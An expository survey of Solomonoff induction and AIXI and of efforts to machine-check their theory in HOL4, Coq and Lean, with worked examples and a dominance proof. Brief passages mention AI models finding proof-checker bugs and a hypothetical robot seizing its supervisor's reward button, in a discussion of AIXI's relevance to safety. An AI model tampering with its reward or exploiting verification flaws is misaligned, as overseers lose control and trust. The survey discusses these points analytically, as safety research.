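# Machine-checking Solomonoff induction and AIXI as a basis for agent theory

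## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and proof assistants

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as symbols arrive. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, though Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Leonid Levin with the first rigorous version, a few years later. AIXI is an idealized agent that uses the same kind of weighting to choose actions. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Solomonoff's theory with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error.

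No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly. The theory consists of definitions and theorems, so its value depends on its proofs. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a proof after someone has written the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. Mathematicians call this work formalizing, or mechanizing, a theory.

### Semimeasures

The data are finite strings over a finite alphabet, for simplicity the bits 0 and 1. The empty string is written ε, and x0 and x1 are the string x followed by a 0 or a 1. A probability measure on infinite sequences amounts to a function μ that gives each finite string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. So μ(ε) = 1, and μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1), since the bit after x must be 0 or 1.

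A semimeasure ν only has to satisfy inequalities. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that covers much of the theory, gives them as

ν(ε) ≤ 1, and ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every string x.

The probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions can sum to less than the probability of the string itself. Suppose a machine starts by flipping a fair coin twice. If both flips are heads, it prints a single 0 and then nothing more. If the first is heads and the second is tails, it prints 0s forever. If the first is tails, it prints 1s forever. Let ν(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. Then ν(0) = ν(1) = 1/2, ν(00) = 1/4, ν(01) = ν(10) = 0 and ν(11) = 1/2. The sum ν(10) + ν(11) equals ν(1), but ν(00) + ν(01) is 1/4 less than ν(0), because the machine stalls after printing a single 0 with probability 1/4.

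Predictive probabilities have the same gap. After an initial 0, the conditional probability of another 0 is ν(00)/ν(0) = 1/2 and that of a 1 is 0, so they sum to 1/2. Solomonoff's normalization rescales these probabilities at every step so that they sum to 1. Some authors prefer to keep the gap and read it as the probability that the sequence, or the universe, ends. Sterkenburg is not persuaded, because if bit sequences can encode anything, they could also encode the end of the universe. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity, since they come with a weaker notion of computability under which a class of hypotheses can contain its own universal member.

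That weaker notion is lower semicomputability. A semimeasure ν is lower semicomputable if some program, given a string x and a stage s, outputs a rational number that never decreases as s grows and that converges to ν(x). Each output is a correct lower bound, but its distance from ν(x) is unknown. For example, the coin-flipping machine could be changed so that on heads followed by tails it prints one 0, starts a long unrelated computation, and prints more 0s only if that computation finishes. Then ν(00) is 1/4 if the computation finishes and 0 otherwise. While it runs, an observer has only the lower bound 0, which may later rise to 1/4 or stay at 0 forever. In this single case ν(00) is still computable, because it is one of two known fractions and some program outputs the right one. But if a machine does this for infinitely many strings, each with its own computation, no single program can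 compute all the values.

### Solomonoff's prior

The coin-flipper is a crude example of a monotone Turing machine. Such a machine reads its input tape and writes its output tape from left to right, never erasing output, and has a work tape for scratch calculations. If the input tape is filled with fair coin flips, any monotone machine T defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which gives each string x the probability that T's output begins with x. Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine, with a small exception at the empty string ε that Young (2026) mentions in a footnote to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. Every output begins with ε, so every machine gives ε weight 1, but the definition of a semimeasure allows less.

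A universal monotone machine U can imitate all the others. Its input begins with a code for some machine T and continues with whatever T is to read. Solomonoff's prior M is the semimeasure that U defines: M(x) is the probability that U, reading coin flips, prints something that begins with x. As a sum,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over the minimal programs p for x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, spell out what "minimal" means: at the step when U writes the last bit of x, it has read exactly p and no further. A minimal program of 10 bits adds 1/1024 to the sum, and one of 30 bits adds about a billionth. Random processes get in along with deterministic ones, because a program may consist of a short code for a sampler followed by bits that the sampler uses as its source of randomness.

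There is another way to write the prior, as an explicit mixture of hypotheses. It needs prefix complexity K. Take a universal machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another valid program; K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. The condition on programs guarantees that the numbers 2^(−K(x)), summed over all strings, come to at most 1, so they can serve as weights. To extend K to semimeasures, Leike lists all monotone machines and takes K(ν) to be the complexity of ν's index in the list. The universal mixture is then

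ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν,

and it agrees with M up to a constant factor.

These weights are only one possible convention. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weighs each ν by the chance that a random input tape begins with some code for it, so a hypothesis with many codes gets more weight than one with a single code of the same length. This shortens several proofs, but the weights themselves are probably no longer lower semicomputable. Anyone who formalizes the theory has to pick one version and use it throughout.

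The predicted probability that a comes next after x is M(xa)/M(x). For example, a toy mixture might contain two hypotheses, "always 0" with weight 1/4 and "fair coin" with weight 1/2. After the data 0000, "always 0" keeps its whole 1/4, since it gave these data probability 1, and "fair coin" keeps 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. The odds of "always 0" against "fair coin" have risen from 1:2 to 8:1, and the mixture gives another 0 the probability 17/18. Solomonoff induction does the same with infinitely many hypotheses.

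M also depends on the choice of U. Any two universal machines give priors within a constant factor of each other, but the constant can be enormous. Sterkenburg points out that, for a given string, switching machines can change the probability by any ratio. He reports that many see this as a main challenge for the theory.

### The agent

In sequence prediction, the predictions don't affect the sequence, but in AIXI's setting the agent's actions can affect what it receives next. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy gives a distribution over the next action for each history. An environment gives a distribution over the next percept for each history and action, though its probabilities may sum to less than one, as in a semimeasure.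 Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose rewards come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

Rewards could add up to infinity over infinitely many steps, so the theory multiplies the reward at step t by a discount factor γ_t, where the factors have a finite sum. Leike also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and percepts. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected discounted sum of future rewards.

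AIXI's hypotheses are environments. It starts from a universal mixture of them that gives simpler environments more weight, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture. AIXI considers every possible future sequence of alternating actions and percepts, weighs each by the probability the mixture gives it, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. After each new percept, it updates the weights and plans again.

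Suppose only two environments still matter. In one, with weight 0.6, pressing the left button always gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives nothing; in the other, with weight 0.4, the rewards are reversed. AIXI presses left, and from the reward it can tell which environment it is in. Its plan already allows for this, because its later actions depend on the percepts it receives before them.

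*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with the prior's weights. In any particular environment, some other agent may do better.

Two assumptions behind this picture have led to theories of their own. The first is that Solomonoff's Bayesian reasoner can work out every consequence of every hypothesis, so it cannot be uncertain about a purely logical question, such as whether a given long computation ends in an even number. The second is that the true environment is among the hypotheses, which Leike calls the realizable case. Guarantees for Bayesian learners generally need this assumption.

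Logical induction assigns prices to logical sentences and revises them each day, so that no efficiently computable trader who bets at those prices can gain without limit while risking only a bounded amount. It addresses uncertainty about logic, since the prices can be reasonable long before anyone has proved or refuted the sentences.

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single probability distribution with a convex set of distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. This addresses the problem of a true environment outside the hypothesis class, because the class may still contain a partial description of an environment that is too complex to be included itself.

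### What a checked proof guarantees

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Others include HOL4, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib, Lean's large library of verified mathematics, as his main reason for using Lean. Mathlib already contains the real numbers and infinite sums, so someone who formalizes a theorem about M in Lean does not have to build them first.

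People seldom write out each inference by hand. They use tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps, and increasingly AI. These tools don't have to be reliable, because the kernel, a small piece of software that implements the rules of the logic, checks the complete proof against those rules. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives trustworthiness as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate.

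Kernels can still have bugs, though these are now a lesser concern for a theory like this one. The July release notes *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of False, and therefore of any theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in such discoveries during the year, as AI models became good at finding bugs, though he had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. The remedy is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that one of these, con-leche, comes with a proof of its consistency relative to set theory, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision.

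Unfinished proofs are a more ordinary risk. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a proof and then treats the statement as if it held. Large projects do this deliberately so that they can state the main lemmas first and prove them later. But Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on is still a "sorry". A command that prints the theorem's axioms reveals the gap. For a finished proof, it lists at most three standard axioms: one stating that equivalent propositions are equal, a choice principle, and a rule about quotients. Any other axiom on the list is an added assumption, and the theorem holds only if that assumption does. In algorithmic information theory, someone in a hurry could add an axiom for a claim that textbooks leave unproved. For example, *A Technical Introduction* notes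 that the standard textbook, by Li and Vitányi, calls a computable listing of all monotone machines "clearly" possible and gives no proof.

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of a complicated formula named TheRiemannHypothesis that is not the Riemann hypothesis. When Levent Alpöge released a real proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean, a good part of the checking concerned the statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four points to check: the statement is right, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. The comparison was mechanical because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the Lean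 community asks that a Lean expert confirm the match with the informal claim. Proofs are often released before such checks are done. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet tested that code systematically.

Copying Leike's formula for Solomonoff's prior literally into Lean would define the wrong function. Leike writes M(x) as the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p on which U's output begins with x, and leaves it to the reader to keep only the minimal programs. Without that restriction the sum diverges, because if p yields x, so does every extension of p, and for each n the 2^n extensions by n bits together add as much to the sum as p does. Mathlib gives a divergent sum of real numbers the value 0, so M would be 0 on every string, and Lean would accept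 a short, valid proof that M is a semimeasure. With the nonnegative numbers extended by infinity, M would be infinite on every string, and the central theorem that M is at least a constant times every other lower semicomputable semimeasure would become trivial. In both cases, checking the file for "sorry" or extra axioms would not reveal the error.

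## What has been machine-checked so far and why more is wanted

The weights in Leike's universal mixture depend on Kolmogorov complexity (K), so formalizing the mixture starts with K. Most of the machine-checked work to date is about K. Work on Solomonoff's prior followed only in 2026, and nobody appears to have published a machine-checked definition of AIXI.

### Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4

In 2021, Elliot Catt and Michael Norrish published what they believed to be the first mechanization of Kolmogorov complexity. They worked in HOL4 and named theorems about AIXI as their eventual goal. Catt's 2022 doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, supervised by Hutter, reprints the paper.

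Their definition starts from a machine U that takes a string and either returns another string or never halts. K_U(x) is the length of the shortest p with U(p) = x, or infinity if there is no such p. U counts as universal if for every computable function f there is a string g such that U, given g followed by x, returns f(x). The invariance theorem says that a universal U is never much worse than any other machine V:

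K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, where c doesn't depend on x.

The reason is that U can read a code for V and then run V's shortest program for x.

They also proved that no program computes K. If one did, another program could take a number m, go through the strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. But that program together with m describes the string in only about log m + c bits. So m ≤ log m + c for every m, which is false when m is large. About a third of the HOL4 proof shows that the length of a number's binary code behaves like a logarithm, a step that a textbook proof would omit.

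The Kraft inequality matters more for Solomonoff induction, because it ensures that the weights 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1. It states that the numbers 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1 when p ranges over a prefix-free set, meaning a set of strings in which no string is the beginning of another. It can be proved by assigning to each p the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with p, which has length 2^(−|p|). Two of these intervals can overlap only if one string begins with the other, so the lengths for a prefix-free set add up to at most 1. Catt and Norrish avoided infinite sums by proving, for every n, that the strings shorter than n contribute at most 1. They then applied this to the programs on which a prefix-free universal machine halts. The bound on the weights 2^(−K(x)) follows, since different strings have different shortest programs.

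Catt gives the number of lines that each part took:

| Part of the mechanization | Lines of HOL4 |
|---|---|
| Background on strings and natural numbers | 1,250 |
| Kraft inequality, both directions | 2,031 |
| Definitions of K and the invariance theorem | 254 |
| Uncomputability of K | 528 |
| Inequalities for plain complexity | 822 |
| Inequalities for prefix complexity | 929 |

The total is 5,814 lines, of which the definition that everything else depends on takes fewer than 300. The inequalities were the most involved part. A typical one bounds K(x) by the complexity of the pair (x, y) plus a constant, and proving it requires writing a program that extracts x from the pair and showing that the program is correct. Some of the results are weak. For example, the bound on the plain complexity of a pair has an error term of 2|y|, twice the length of y, although K(y) is never more than |y|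 plus a constant. The sharp versions for prefix complexity were left for later.

Catt and Norrish used the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function, instead of the Turing machines that textbooks usually use. Norrish had already built a library for it in HOL4, and HOL4's simplifier can evaluate lambda terms symbolically, so proving that a small program does its job takes much less work. They also tried building functions from the basic operations of recursion theory, but found it tedious to encode everything as numbers. For K, the choice of model hardly matters. Solomonoff's prior is a little more awkward, because the usual definition of a minimal program refers to the machine's input tape, and a lambda term has no tape. Continuing with the lambda calculus would mean restating the definition in terms of functions, for example by requiring that a longer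 input can only extend the output.

The thesis lists several topics it leaves unformalized, including Solomonoff's distribution, its relation to K, and the relation between K and Shannon entropy. It also leaves out the fact that a program can approximate K from above, which places K in the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard classification of uncomputable objects. The hierarchy itself would first have to be formalized in HOL4. Catt expected that proving the semimeasure properties of the universal prior would require measure theory and computability theory together. How useful the later projects are for AIXI depends on whether they combine the two.

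### Computability without a machine in Coq

A few months later Nils Lauermann, then a bachelor's student at Saarland University, mechanized Kolmogorov complexity in Coq without defining any model of computation. *A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory* (Lauermann, 2021) relies on Coq's constructive logic, in which defining a function from numbers to numbers requires a rule for calculating it. Synthetic computability therefore treats every such function as computable. Lauermann states this as an axiom in the slides of a talk, *A synthetic undecidability proof of Kolmogorov complexity* (2021). The axiom is a form of Church's thesis: there is an interpreter T such that every total function on the natural numbers has a code that T can run.

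Lauermann mechanized proofs of the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity and of its uncomputability. He also proved that no program can produce an infinite list containing only incompressible numbers, those without a description shorter than themselves, and mechanized a theorem of Martin Kummer's that gives a lower bound on how many numbers of each length are incompressible. He did not mechanize Kummer's harder theorem, on how the compressible numbers encode the halting problem.

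However, Lauermann's axiom contradicts ordinary mathematics. Let g(c) be one more than the output of T when it runs code c on input c, or 0 if that run never ends. With classical logic and a choice principle, g is a total function. By the axiom, g has some code c, and then g(c) = g(c) + 1. Lean's standard axioms include choice, so adding Lauermann's axiom to Mathlib would make every statement provable. Even within Coq, K has to be a relation between a number and its complexity, because the axiom would make it computable if it were a function from numbers to numbers. AIXI's policy is uncomputable too, so it would also have to be defined as a relation.

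Forster, Kunze and Lauermann (2022), in *Synthetic Kolmogorov Complexity in Coq*, generalized the approach. They assumed only an abstract universal function and did not need Markov's principle, a weak classical assumption that a search which cannot run forever must end. Trucchi, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Exploring randomness computably*, extend this work towards prefix complexity and random infinite sequences. This may well be the most elegant route for results about computability alone. But AIXI also needs expectations over infinite histories and a best policy among uncountably many, and most existing formal mathematics for these is classical.

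### The Lean library

In *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity*, Alexey Milovanov (2026) announced a Lean 4 version on the Lean community's chat forum on 23 February. Its first results were roughly those at the start of the HOL4 work: a universal machine, invariance, the bound K(x) ≤ |x| + c, and uncomputability. It also included the counting argument that incompressible strings exist, since there are 2^n strings of length n but only 2^n − 1 shorter programs. Unlike the HOL4 work, it was built on Mathlib's partial recursive functions, so its definitions can be used together with Mathlib's real numbers, infinite sums and measures.

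By June the library had a second layer. Its description at the time, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, lists prefix machines, the Kraft inequality with its converse, lower semicomputable semimeasures, and lemmas about mixtures and dominance. It also says this layer is not a finished textbook theory. In particular, it does not claim the full coding theorem, which equates K(x) with the negative logarithm of the universal probability of x, up to a constant.

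The November description, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, is much longer. Most of the library follows a textbook by Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin, and a script generates a table showing which items in the book the library covers. The coverage is selective, but it extends to monotone complexity, algorithmic randomness and Shannon entropy. It also now includes Solomonoff induction and theorems about prediction, which fill two of the gaps that Catt named. Some entries are more abstract than they sound. For example, the incompleteness theorems apply to any formal system that meets certain conditions, so someone who wants the result for ordinary arithmetic still has to show that arithmetic meets them. The description doesn't list policies, value functions or AIXI.

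A change counts as complete only after a script passes. The script looks for "sorry" and other forbidden constructs, builds the whole library, treats warnings as failures and checks which axioms the theorems use. A wrong definition could still get through, but the project has repeatedly found printed claims that fail under its definitions, which is some indirect evidence against that. It contains counterexamples to claims in a paper on dynamical systems and to a lemma in Milovanov's own earlier work on prediction. These counterexamples could not exist if the definitions were vacuous, so that every lemma about them held trivially. The project also works around what looks like a gap in a 2014 proof about random strings, though nobody has confirmed that reading with the paper's authors.

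Other people have begun to use the library. *Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance* (Hou, 2026) settled three of Hutter's open problems about information distance. The information distance between two strings is, up to a constant, the length of the shortest program that produces one from the other, in whichever direction needs the longer program. One problem asked whether strings can be chosen so that their information distances match the distances between points of an integer lattice, up to a small error. Hou proved that they cannot, even for a single line of points. If the distances among strings x_0, x_1, …, x_n matched those of such a line with error at most E, then going from x_0 to x_n through any x_i would be at most 3E longer than going directly. For any two endpoints, at most 2^(3E+C) strings can satisfy this condition,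 where C is a fixed constant. Only a bounded number of points can share a string, so a long enough line cannot be matched.

The formal proof draws heavily on the library, including an optimal prefix machine, the existence of random infinite sequences and a theorem that characterizes them by the complexity of their beginnings. It also uses an exact chain rule for prefix complexity, the kind of sharp result that the HOL4 project had postponed. ChatGPT wrote both the informal proofs and the Lean code. Hou reviewed the informal proofs and checked that the hypotheses and conclusions of the main formal theorems match those in the paper. Hutter's proof that information distance satisfies the triangle inequality once the constant is large enough has not been formalized, but the negative results don't need it. Hou's project is fairly good evidence that someone who didn't write the library can use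 it, at least with AI help and for questions about prefix complexity. It is no evidence about the monotone machines behind Solomonoff's prior, because the proof doesn't use them.

A newcomer has to be careful about versions. Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026), the library's page in Lean's package index, lists three releases between mid-September and mid-November, each for a different version of Lean. The newest is numbered 0.2.0, lower than September's 0.3.0. Hou dealt with this by naming the exact commit of the library that the proof uses.

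*IcTheory*, a Lean project about a theory of incremental compression, does not build on it and instead defines its own universal machine, conditional complexity and prefix complexity. Both projects use Mathlib, but a theorem about one project's K does not carry over to the other's until somebody proves that the two agree up to a constant. Each new definition of a universal machine requires more of these proofs, which is a reason to settle on shared definitions before anyone formalizes agents.

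### Whether AIXI is the right basis

The case for extending this work to agents depends on how relevant AIXI is to the questions people want answered. Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, has argued at length that it is relevant. His sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes AIXI theory as a central paradigm for agent foundations, the study of how an ideal agent in the world would reason and choose. Many in that field regard AIXI mainly as an example of what goes wrong. Wyeth wants them to prove its alleged failures as theorems, and expects some to be repairable.

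Wyeth originally promised rebuttals in his best-known post on the subject, *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI*. He now calls that a drastic overstatement and says that many of the criticisms are roughly right but not formal enough. The most common criticism is that AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it, whereas a real agent is a physical part of the world. Wyeth accepts this, but answers that other approaches have the same problem, that humans got by for a long time while believing their minds were separate from matter, and that a small change to AIXI may be enough. The last point is a conjecture, and the human analogy does little to support it, since humans were part of the physical world whatever they believed.

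One of the exchanges shows how a formal definition could help. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an implementation of AIXI would learn physics and conclude that the computer it runs on produces its actions. On that hypothesis its choices make no difference, so it would plan only for far-fetched cases in which they do, and behave erratically. Wyeth objects that Hutter's environments receive the actions as a free input. A hypothesis doesn't have to explain where the actions come from, so a physical explanation of them only makes it longer. Whether he is right about Hutter's AIXI depends on whether environments take actions as arguments or predict them along with the percepts. These are different types of function, so an author defining AIXI in Lean would have to choose between them. Wyeth mentions that Hutter's older book also tries to plan with a joint distribution over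 actions and percepts, an attempt he considers flawed because the distribution is not of the required kind. Confusions like this are easy to miss in prose. But a formal definition wouldn't show which version resembles a machine somebody might build.

A commenter on the same post pointed out that real systems can at best approximate AIXI, and that a theorem about AIXI doesn't automatically hold for its approximations. Formalizers would therefore need a separate theorem to transfer each result. Wyeth agreed that the post should address this. Another commenter objected to treating the reward signal as the agent's goal. Wyeth replied that the use of rewards reflects the time when Hutter wrote, and that the theory also works with a broad class of other utility functions. Choosing one that matches human values is then roughly the whole alignment problem, which AIXI separates from the rest but doesn't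 solve. This suggests that a formalization should define value for general utility functions from the start, with discounted reward as a special case.

AIXI Labs, an AI safety organization launched in July 2026 with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, intends to describe risks and safety measures as variants of AIXI and apply the results to agents based on language models. Its founders believe that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they say this claim needs to be made more rigorous. Their more modest argument is that textbook reinforcement learning tends to assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, and so leaves out the irreversible mistakes that matter most for safety. AIXI's environments can contain traps of this kind, and the founders know of no efficient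 algorithm with guarantees in such a general setting.

One commenter finds it plausible that one can define, in theory, a sequence of agents that approaches something like AIXI, but sees little reason to think that the systems companies actually train approach it. AIXI treats the reward as the thing to maximize, while developers use it as a signal of the behavior they want. A robot that maximizes the reward gains just as much by seizing its supervisor's reward button as by doing its job. Developers have so far settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on short, relatively secure tasks, partly, the commenter thinks, because the reward works as a signal there. On this view, advanced AI is solving a different problem from AIXI's, closer to an assistance game, in which the agent has to find out what a person wants.

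The founders answered other commenters in the thread but not this one. When asked whether the research might make dangerous agents more capable, they replied that they would, if anything, advise against training language models to be more like AIXI. They also called language models the best known approximation to AIXI. This claim is easier to defend for the part of AIXI that predicts than for the part that pursues reward, which the unanswered commenter had criticized.

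Wyeth had answered a related objection in March, in the comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. An otherwise sympathetic reader complained that AIXI has a built-in goal, so the model leaves out the possibility that training produces a system with some other goal. Wyeth replied that AIXI also has to learn how its rewards arise, and that a bad hypothesis with too much prior weight could give it a lasting false belief about them, which might look much like a wrong goal from outside. He added that trained systems get rewards across a very wide range of tasks, and he suspects that a system that generalizes well enough to be dangerous would also generalize to seeking reward. He isn't confident of this, and he concedes that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all.

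The commenter in July has the stronger position on current systems, because Wyeth's argument is a guess about how training generalizes. Confirming it would take experiments on trained models, not a theorem about AIXI. A proof assistant could check the theoretical claim, though, once somebody has defined the agents and the sense in which they converge. The same is true of the safety guarantees for cautious variants of AIXI, which AIXI Labs hopes to bring to real agents. One of the organization's open questions, about turning the universal semimeasure into a probability measure, concerns objects that the Lean library already defines. Another, about agents that reason about themselves as they improve, can't be stated there yet because the library doesn't define agents.

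## Listing all semimeasures and proving dominance

The universal mixture is a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Its existence is trivial in one sense. Each of these semimeasures has a program, and programs are countable, so one can number the semimeasures 1, 2, 3, …, give number i the weight 2^(−i) and add them up. The sum dominates each of them. Gács makes this observation in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* and adds that it remains only to prove that the sum can itself be lower semicomputable. This requires a numbering that a program can follow.

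The standard construction keeps every program and repairs the output of those that don't approximate a semimeasure, because no program can pick out the ones that do. Given any computation, we can write a program that gives the lower bound 0 for every string while the computation runs, and the lower bound 2 for the empty string if the computation finishes. This program approximates a semimeasure exactly when the computation never finishes, so a test for whether a program approximates a semimeasure would solve the halting problem.

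### Repairing a program's output

For a program p and a string x of length at most t, let f_t(x) be the largest rational number p returns when run for t steps on each of the inputs (x, 0), …, (x, t), or 0 if it returns nothing positive. For longer strings, f_t(x) is 0. This defines a stage f_t for every program, even one that never halts, and f_t(x) never decreases as t grows. If p approximates a semimeasure ν from below, f_t(x) converges to ν(x).

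Gács gives the repair for discrete semimeasures, which assign strings weights that sum to at most 1, with no condition linking a string's weight to those of its extensions. The repair starts from the zero function. At each stage t, it adopts f_t if the values of f_t sum to at most 1, and otherwise keeps the last function it adopted. This check is finite because f_t is positive on only finitely many strings. If p approximates a discrete semimeasure, every f_t passes.

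Prediction needs the other kind, semimeasures on sequences, with ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1). For these, Gács only remarks that a standard technique gives the theorem, and the check above does not work unchanged. Suppose p approximates the semimeasure of the sequence 000…, which gives every string of 0s the value 1. From stage 1 on, let its lower bound for the string 0 be 1 and its lower bound for ε at stage t be 1 − 2^(−t). Both bounds are correct and converge to 1. But at every stage the string 0 has more weight than ε, so the check rejects every stage and the repaired function is zero everywhere. The finished list would still contain this semimeasure, under the number of another program whose bounds pass the check, but someone would have to prove that such a program always exists.

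The remedy is to raise the values that lag behind before checking anything. Set g_t(x) = 0 for strings longer than t and work back from the longest strings to the shortest:

g_t(x) = max( f_t(x), g_t(x0) + g_t(x1) ).

Only the condition at the empty string can now fail. The repair accepts g_t if g_t(ε) ≤ 1, and otherwise keeps the last accepted stage. μ_p denotes the limit of the accepted stages.

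Here is a program that goes wrong at stage 3. It never returns anything for strings of two or more bits, so each stage has only three values, for the empty string, 0 and 1.

| Stage | Bounds from p for ε, 0, 1 | After raising | Accepted | Repaired values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | yes | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 | yes | 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 3 | 1, 1/2, 5/8 | 9/8, 1/2, 5/8 | no | 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

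At stage 2, the bound for ε is less than the sum of the bounds for 0 and 1, and raising it to 3/4 restores the inequality. At stage 3, the bounds for 0 and 1 sum to 9/8, which is impossible for a semimeasure because its value at ε is at most 1. The bounds never decrease, so every later stage fails too, and the values of μ_p stay at 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

The result is always a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Every g_t satisfies g_t(x) ≥ g_t(x0) + g_t(x1) by construction, and an accepted one also satisfies g_t(ε) ≤ 1. Because f_t never decreases as t grows, g_t doesn't either. The accepted stages are therefore a nondecreasing sequence of semimeasures bounded by 1, so they converge. The first inequality involves only three values, so it also holds in the limit. Each stage involves only finitely many rational numbers, so a program can compute it exactly.

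The repair also leaves every genuine semimeasure unchanged. If f_t(x) converges to ν(x) for a semimeasure ν, then g_t(x) ≤ ν(x) for every x, by induction from long strings to short ones. For strings longer than t, g_t is 0. For a shorter string x, assume the claim for x0 and x1. Then g_t(x0) + g_t(x1) ≤ ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x). Since f_t(x) ≤ ν(x) too, g_t(x), which is the larger of f_t(x) and g_t(x0) + g_t(x1), is at most ν(x). Therefore g_t(ε) ≤ 1, and the repair never rejects a stage. Since g_t(x) lies between f_t(x) and ν(x), it converges to ν(x).

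### The mixture and dominance

One program can carry out this repair for all p, given p, t and x as inputs. Number the programs 0, 1, 2, … and choose positive rational weights w(p) that a program can compute and that add up to at most 1, for example w(p) = 2^(−(p+1)). The universal mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ w(p) μ_p(x), over all p.

The mixture ξ is a semimeasure because each term satisfies the inequalities and the weights add up to at most 1. Its approximation from below at stage t is the weighted sum of the stage-t values of the first t programs. These sums never fall as t grows. They converge to ξ(x) because they never exceed it and any finite number of terms eventually gets as close as one likes to its limit.

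Dominance takes one line. All terms are nonnegative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(p) μ_p(x) for every x.

With the weights above, semimeasure number 9 is at most 1,024 times as large as ξ on any string. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) point out in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that Solomonoff's predictions converge for any prior that dominates every semimeasure in the list in this way.

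Since ξ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, it has an index in the list and is one of the terms in its own sum. A mixture over another countable class may fall outside that class, as *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* notes.

### No computable measure is universal

The computable probability measures are such a class. They would be more natural hypotheses because they have no missing probability to interpret, but a diagonal argument shows that none of them is universal. Sterkenburg traces the idea to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

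Suppose a program can compute ρ(x) to any requested accuracy, and suppose ρ dominates every computable measure. We build a sequence z one bit at a time, always adding a bit with low conditional probability under ρ. Sterkenburg picks a bit with conditional probability at most 1/2. This step needs care in a proof assistant, because both probabilities may be exactly 1/2, and then a program cannot confirm the bound for either bit, however accurate its approximations. A slightly weaker bound is enough. We improve the approximations until they confirm ρ(z0) < 0.6 ρ(z) or ρ(z1) < 0.6 ρ(z), and add the corresponding bit. The search ends because at least one of the two values is at most half of ρ(z), and ρ(z) is positive since ρ dominates the fair coin measure.

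ρ gives the first n bits of z a probability of at most 0.6^n, which is below 0.00004 for n = 20. A program produces z, so the measure that gives every beginning of z probability 1 is computable. If ρ dominated this measure, its probability for every beginning of z would stay above a fixed positive constant, which is impossible because 0.6^n tends to 0.

The argument doesn't apply to ξ. To confirm that ξ(z0) < 0.6 ξ(z), a program needs an upper bound on ξ(z0), and the stages give only lower bounds. Sterkenburg compares this to a result in computability theory. No program can list all the computable functions that are defined everywhere, because adding 1 along the diagonal of the list gives a new one. If the list also includes functions that are undefined for some inputs, the diagonal value may be undefined, so there is no contradiction.

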